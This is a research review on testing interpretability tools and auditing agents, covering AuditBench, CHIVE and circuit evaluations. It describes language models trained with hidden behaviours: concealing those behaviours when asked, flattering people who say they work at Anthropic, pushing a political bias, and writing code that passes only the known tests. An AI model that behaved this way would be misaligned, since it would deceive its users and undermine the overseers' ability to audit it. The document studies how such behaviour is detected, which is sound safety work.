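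Explanations helped most on a dataset of emotions whose classes included near-synonyms such as anger and annoyance. This fits the idea that simulators rely on explanations only when they can't easily solve the task themselves. Poché and colleagues caution that their results don't prove the simulators ignored the explanations, because the explanations may have contained little useful information.

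Hiding the class names creates a different shortcut. Poché and colleagues added a deliberately uninformative explanation that names the predicted class, for example by pairing "Class_0" with the concept "surgeon". When the real names were visible, this explanation was no better than giving no explanation. When the names were hidden, it beat every other method, scoring 2.2 points higher than the SAE and 13.8 points higher than no explanation. It reveals to the simulator what "Class_0" means, but nothing about how the classifier works.

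This weakens the earlier ConSim ranking, which combined results with visible and hidden names. In the new study, the methods differed mostly when the names were hidden, so a high rank may partly reflect how clearly a method's words reveal the classes. The ranking could still be right, since the word "teeth" is also useful information about a classifier that recognises dentists. But the score doesn't separate the benefit of revealing the classes from the benefit of describing the classifier. Poché and colleagues recommend including a leaking explanation as a control, choosing harder tasks, and using more texts that the classifier gets wrong.

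Larger simulators, or ones that reason before answering, might behave differently. Hong and Roth showed that people also take shortcuts, but they tested people and language models under different rules. Neither study by Poché and colleagues tested people, so it is unclear whether simulators and people take the same shortcuts on the same questions.

### Agents that look for hidden behaviours

AuditBench, released in February 2026, serves the second purpose. It consists of 56 language models based on Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One model favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic. The models rarely disclose the behaviour when asked about it.

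The investigator agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the target model, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it listed ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another language model checked whether any of them was right. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated this 16 times for each model in each of 13 conditions, for a total of 11,648 audits, far more than a study with human auditors could run.

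| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary chat) | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with automatic prompts | 58.0% |
| Generating the user's side of a conversation, with automatic prompts | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the reply, with automatic prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without automatic prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from another auditing agent, Petri | 30.9% |
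| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

Text completion gives the target model raw text to continue, without speaker labels. This may reveal things the model would hide in a conversation. For "automatic prompts", another language model wrote a varied set of inputs, ran them all and gave the agent the results.

SAEs and the logit lens provided little benefit overall. Tools that examine a model's internals helped most on the quarter of models that were easiest to audit, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On the hardest quarter, no tool of any kind added more than 2.1 percentage points.

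SAEs did make a difference with one model, which criticised proposed laws on AI and was among the easiest. With chat alone, the agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts. With an SAE, it saw features related to regulation, asked about AI policy and succeeded in 8 of 16. But with automatic text completion, it succeeded in 15 of 16.

The results for SAEs and the logit lens apply to a setup in which both tools displayed activations from 50 general questions, after automatic filtering to remove noise. A behaviour that appears only in special circumstances may not show up in the answers to such questions, and a researcher who could choose the questions might learn more.

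The scoring was also lenient, since one correct guess out of ten counted as success and the nine wrong ones carried no penalty. Every model had a planted behaviour, so the benchmark can't show how often an agent would wrongly flag a harmless model. Such false alarms were the main problem for the human team that audited models with decoys.

### Why useful evidence did not lead to correct conclusions

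While developing each tool, Sheshadri and colleagues checked whether its output contained evidence of the hidden behaviour. Some tools that did well on this check didn't help the agent, which they call the tool-to-agent gap.

First, agents made poor use of the tools. In two thirds of the audits that offered text completion, they never used it. When they could choose the first words of the target model's reply, they often chose words the model would probably have written anyway. Automatic prompts helped because they did this work for the agent.

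A tool can also distract an agent from a better strategy. Agents that read Petri's transcripts asked the target model about a third as many questions as agents with chat alone. They did better on a model that gives in to mistaken users, identifying it in 41 of 64 audits compared with 17 with chat alone, but worse on a model that cares strongly about animal welfare, identifying it in 37 compared with 60. Steering towards honesty hurt the audits more, because it often made target models report faults they didn't have, and agents then investigated these false leads.

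Finally, agents sometimes saw relevant evidence but failed to form the right hypothesis. One target model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the known test cases. The SAE displayed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agents then asked general questions about puzzles and code but didn't check for this kind of cheating. A data scientist in Kaur and colleagues' study similarly explained away the spike in age.

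### Explaining behaviour that nobody planted

Planted behaviours may be unusually easy or hard to find with a given tool. In *Would This Change Your Answer?* (August 2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues therefore looked for surprising behaviour in models' answers to real users. Their system, CHIVE, edits a prompt and measures how the behaviour changes. In one case, Gemma-3-27B read a short program containing the function `randomNum(max, min)` and wrote that `randomNum(10, 2)` returns numbers from 2 to 9, when it actually returns numbers from 2 to 11. The model made this mistake in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 after CHIVE renamed the parameters "a" and "b", which suggests that the original names caused the mistake.

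Karvonen and colleagues turned such results into a prediction test. A language model, usually Claude Opus 4.8, read the original conversation and a claim that a certain edit would substantially change the behaviour, then estimated the probability that the claim was true. A claim counted as true if the edit had changed the frequency of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was at most 15 points. The false claims were plausible because CHIVE had selected each one for testing.

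In some conditions the predictor could also use one of three tools up to five times. The first was an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about activations. The second was a natural-language autoencoder, which describes an activation in ordinary words. The third was an SAE with a description of each feature.

None of the tools improved predictions about either target model. Results were similar whether GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions. Karvonen and colleagues measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true claim receives a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one. When they varied how much of Gemma's activations the predictor could see, the uplift in AUROC ranged from −0.012 to +0.004, and every 95 per cent interval included zero. The test included 1,294 claims about Gemma, so these results are fairly strong evidence against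 a large benefit on it.

The tools' outputs improved some of the predictor's predictions but misled it in other cases. The outputs almost always mentioned both the behaviour and the part of the prompt that the edit changed, but rarely connected them. Karvonen and colleagues had a language model check the autoencoder's descriptions for explicit statements that this part of the prompt caused the behaviour. It found such statements for only 0.6 per cent of the claims in which the edit did change the behaviour. In the programming example, a description might mention parameter names and numerical ranges without stating that the names caused the mistake.

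Karvonen and colleagues contrast their result with tests on planted behaviours, where they say such tools clearly help. They suggest that a planted behaviour often appears in the activations as a topic unrelated to the prompt, which makes it easy to notice. The cause of an ordinary mistake is usually in the prompt, so its presence in the activations isn't suspicious. This explanation is plausible, but the contrast is less sharp than they suggest, because SAEs also helped little with the planted behaviours in AuditBench.

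The test excluded activation patching and steering, because changing the model would come close to running the experiment whose result the predictor was supposed to predict. So it doesn't cover the kind of intervention that most of Labarta and colleagues' participants came to trust. Karvonen and colleagues accept that anyone who can run the model could also test an edit directly, without an interpretability tool. They regard the test as a substitute for harder questions whose answers nobody can check, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected it was being tested.

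Another defence of these tools is that they suggest hypotheses for researchers to test by other means. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had revealed the cause of a behaviour. They described only the behaviour to two older Claude models and asked for five possible causes. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least six of ten attempts. The researchers knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made the causes easier to guess. Still, a tool contributes less by suggesting a hypothesis anyone would have thought of than by showing which of several hypotheses is right.

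### Scoring agents against published explanations

Researchers can run the model to check a prediction about an edit, but there is no such answer for the function of a component inside a model. They therefore often compare an agent's description of the function with one published by human experts. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, made this comparison using six published analyses of circuits. One analysis covers how GPT-2 completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Most of the components were attention heads, which move information between token positions.

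Their agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, could use the logit lens and activation patching and inspect what each attention head responded to. It worked in rounds, forming hypotheses and choosing the next experiments, and used its tools about 14 times per component. GPT-5 then matched each of the agent's descriptions to one of the experts'. The agent did fairly well, but no better overall than a language model that received a fixed set of experimental results and answered in one step. Haklay and colleagues found several reasons to treat these scores with caution.

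One problem is that the experts' descriptions were not always accurate. According to one published analysis, one attention head attends to the previous token. But when Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the most attention in only 42 per cent of cases. An agent that reported this inconsistency would lose points for disagreeing with the experts.

The scores also don't reflect how an agent reached its answer. The agent tested whether its hypotheses held for new sentences, for example by replacing the people with a company and a client. The model that answered immediately couldn't run such tests, but received the same credit for the same description. If researchers want agents whose conclusions hold for new cases, they need to score the agents' experiments too.

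Another problem is that a model may recall published findings instead of working them out from the evidence. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the circuit in the Mary and John example, it listed individual heads and their functions without running any experiments. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of having memorised the published result. To test whether the agent relied on memory, the researchers mixed its experimental results with randomly shuffled ones. Performance changed little until the shuffled results made up more than 70 per cent of the mixture, then dropped substantially. The agent therefore needed the experiments to some extent, but its performance when fewer results were shuffled could come either from memory or from patterns still visible in the data.

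As an alternative, Haklay and colleagues swapped the weights of two heads and measured how much the model's output changed. If two heads do the same job, swapping them should make little difference. They used these measurements to score groups of heads on a scale from −1 to 1, where higher scores mean heads resemble others in their own group more than heads in other groups. The experts' groups scored between 0.02 and 0.21, random groups scored between −0.28 and −0.18, and the agent's groups were close to zero on average. This test needs no published explanation, and an agent can't score well on it by repeating memorised wording. However, it only checks which heads belong together, so a group could score well even if its description were wrong.

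### Would a human expert fail too?

An agent and an expert could fail with a tool for the same reason. If an output mentions parameter names and a mistake but doesn't connect them, both have to guess the connection. The fault-finding tests showed that people also have trouble turning evidence into the right hypothesis.

Other failures may be specific to the agent. Claude Haiku 4.5 was already a small model when Sheshadri and colleagues tested it, and it was limited to 25,000 tokens, while the human team that audited models with decoys had far more time. An expert might also think to try text completion with many different prompts, which the agent rarely did without help. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the gap between tools and agents may narrow as agents improve. But an agent can read thousands of feature descriptions that would exhaust a person, so a tool that helps agents might be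 useless to people.

The choice of language model can reverse the result. In a separate experiment, Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain their own behaviour, then gave the explanations to other language models. The explanations helped weak models predict the effects of edits but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. Without data from people, nobody can tell whether the explanations would help experts or mislead them.

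The closest thing to a direct comparison of people and agents involves a single model. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of four human teams found the model's hidden objective, and that Bricken and colleagues later ran agents on the same model. Results from one model aren't enough to tell whether the tools that don't help agents also don't help people.

A paired experiment would give experts and agents the same target models, tools and scoring rules. Each expert would audit several models, each with a different behaviour, using chat alone for some and an extra tool for others. The experimenters would randomly assign tools to audits, then compare how much each tool raised the experts' scores over chat alone with how much it raised the agents' scores.

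Comparing uplifts is better than comparing failures, because some behaviours are hard for everyone. If experts and agents both miss a behaviour with an SAE, they might have missed it with chat alone too.

A first test with experts would need only automatic text completion, which helped agents greatly, and the SAE, which did not. If experts' success rate with text completion rose from 35.5 to 58 per cent, as agents' did, the formula for comparing two formats gives a minimum of about 73 audits per condition to detect the rise. The SAE would need a larger study, because with 73 audits per condition the 95 per cent interval for the experts' uplift would extend about 16 points in each direction, so a result near zero couldn't rule out a useful benefit. Detecting a rise of ten points would take about 370 audits per condition, and more if answers from the same expert are correlated.

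A version that takes less work would skip the audit and give experts and agents the same printed evidence, such as the SAE features from the model that cheated on programming problems. Both would write down their best hypothesis and the next question they would ask. If experts proposed checking for code that works only on the known tests and agents still asked about puzzles, the evidence would be adequate and the problem would be how the agents read it.
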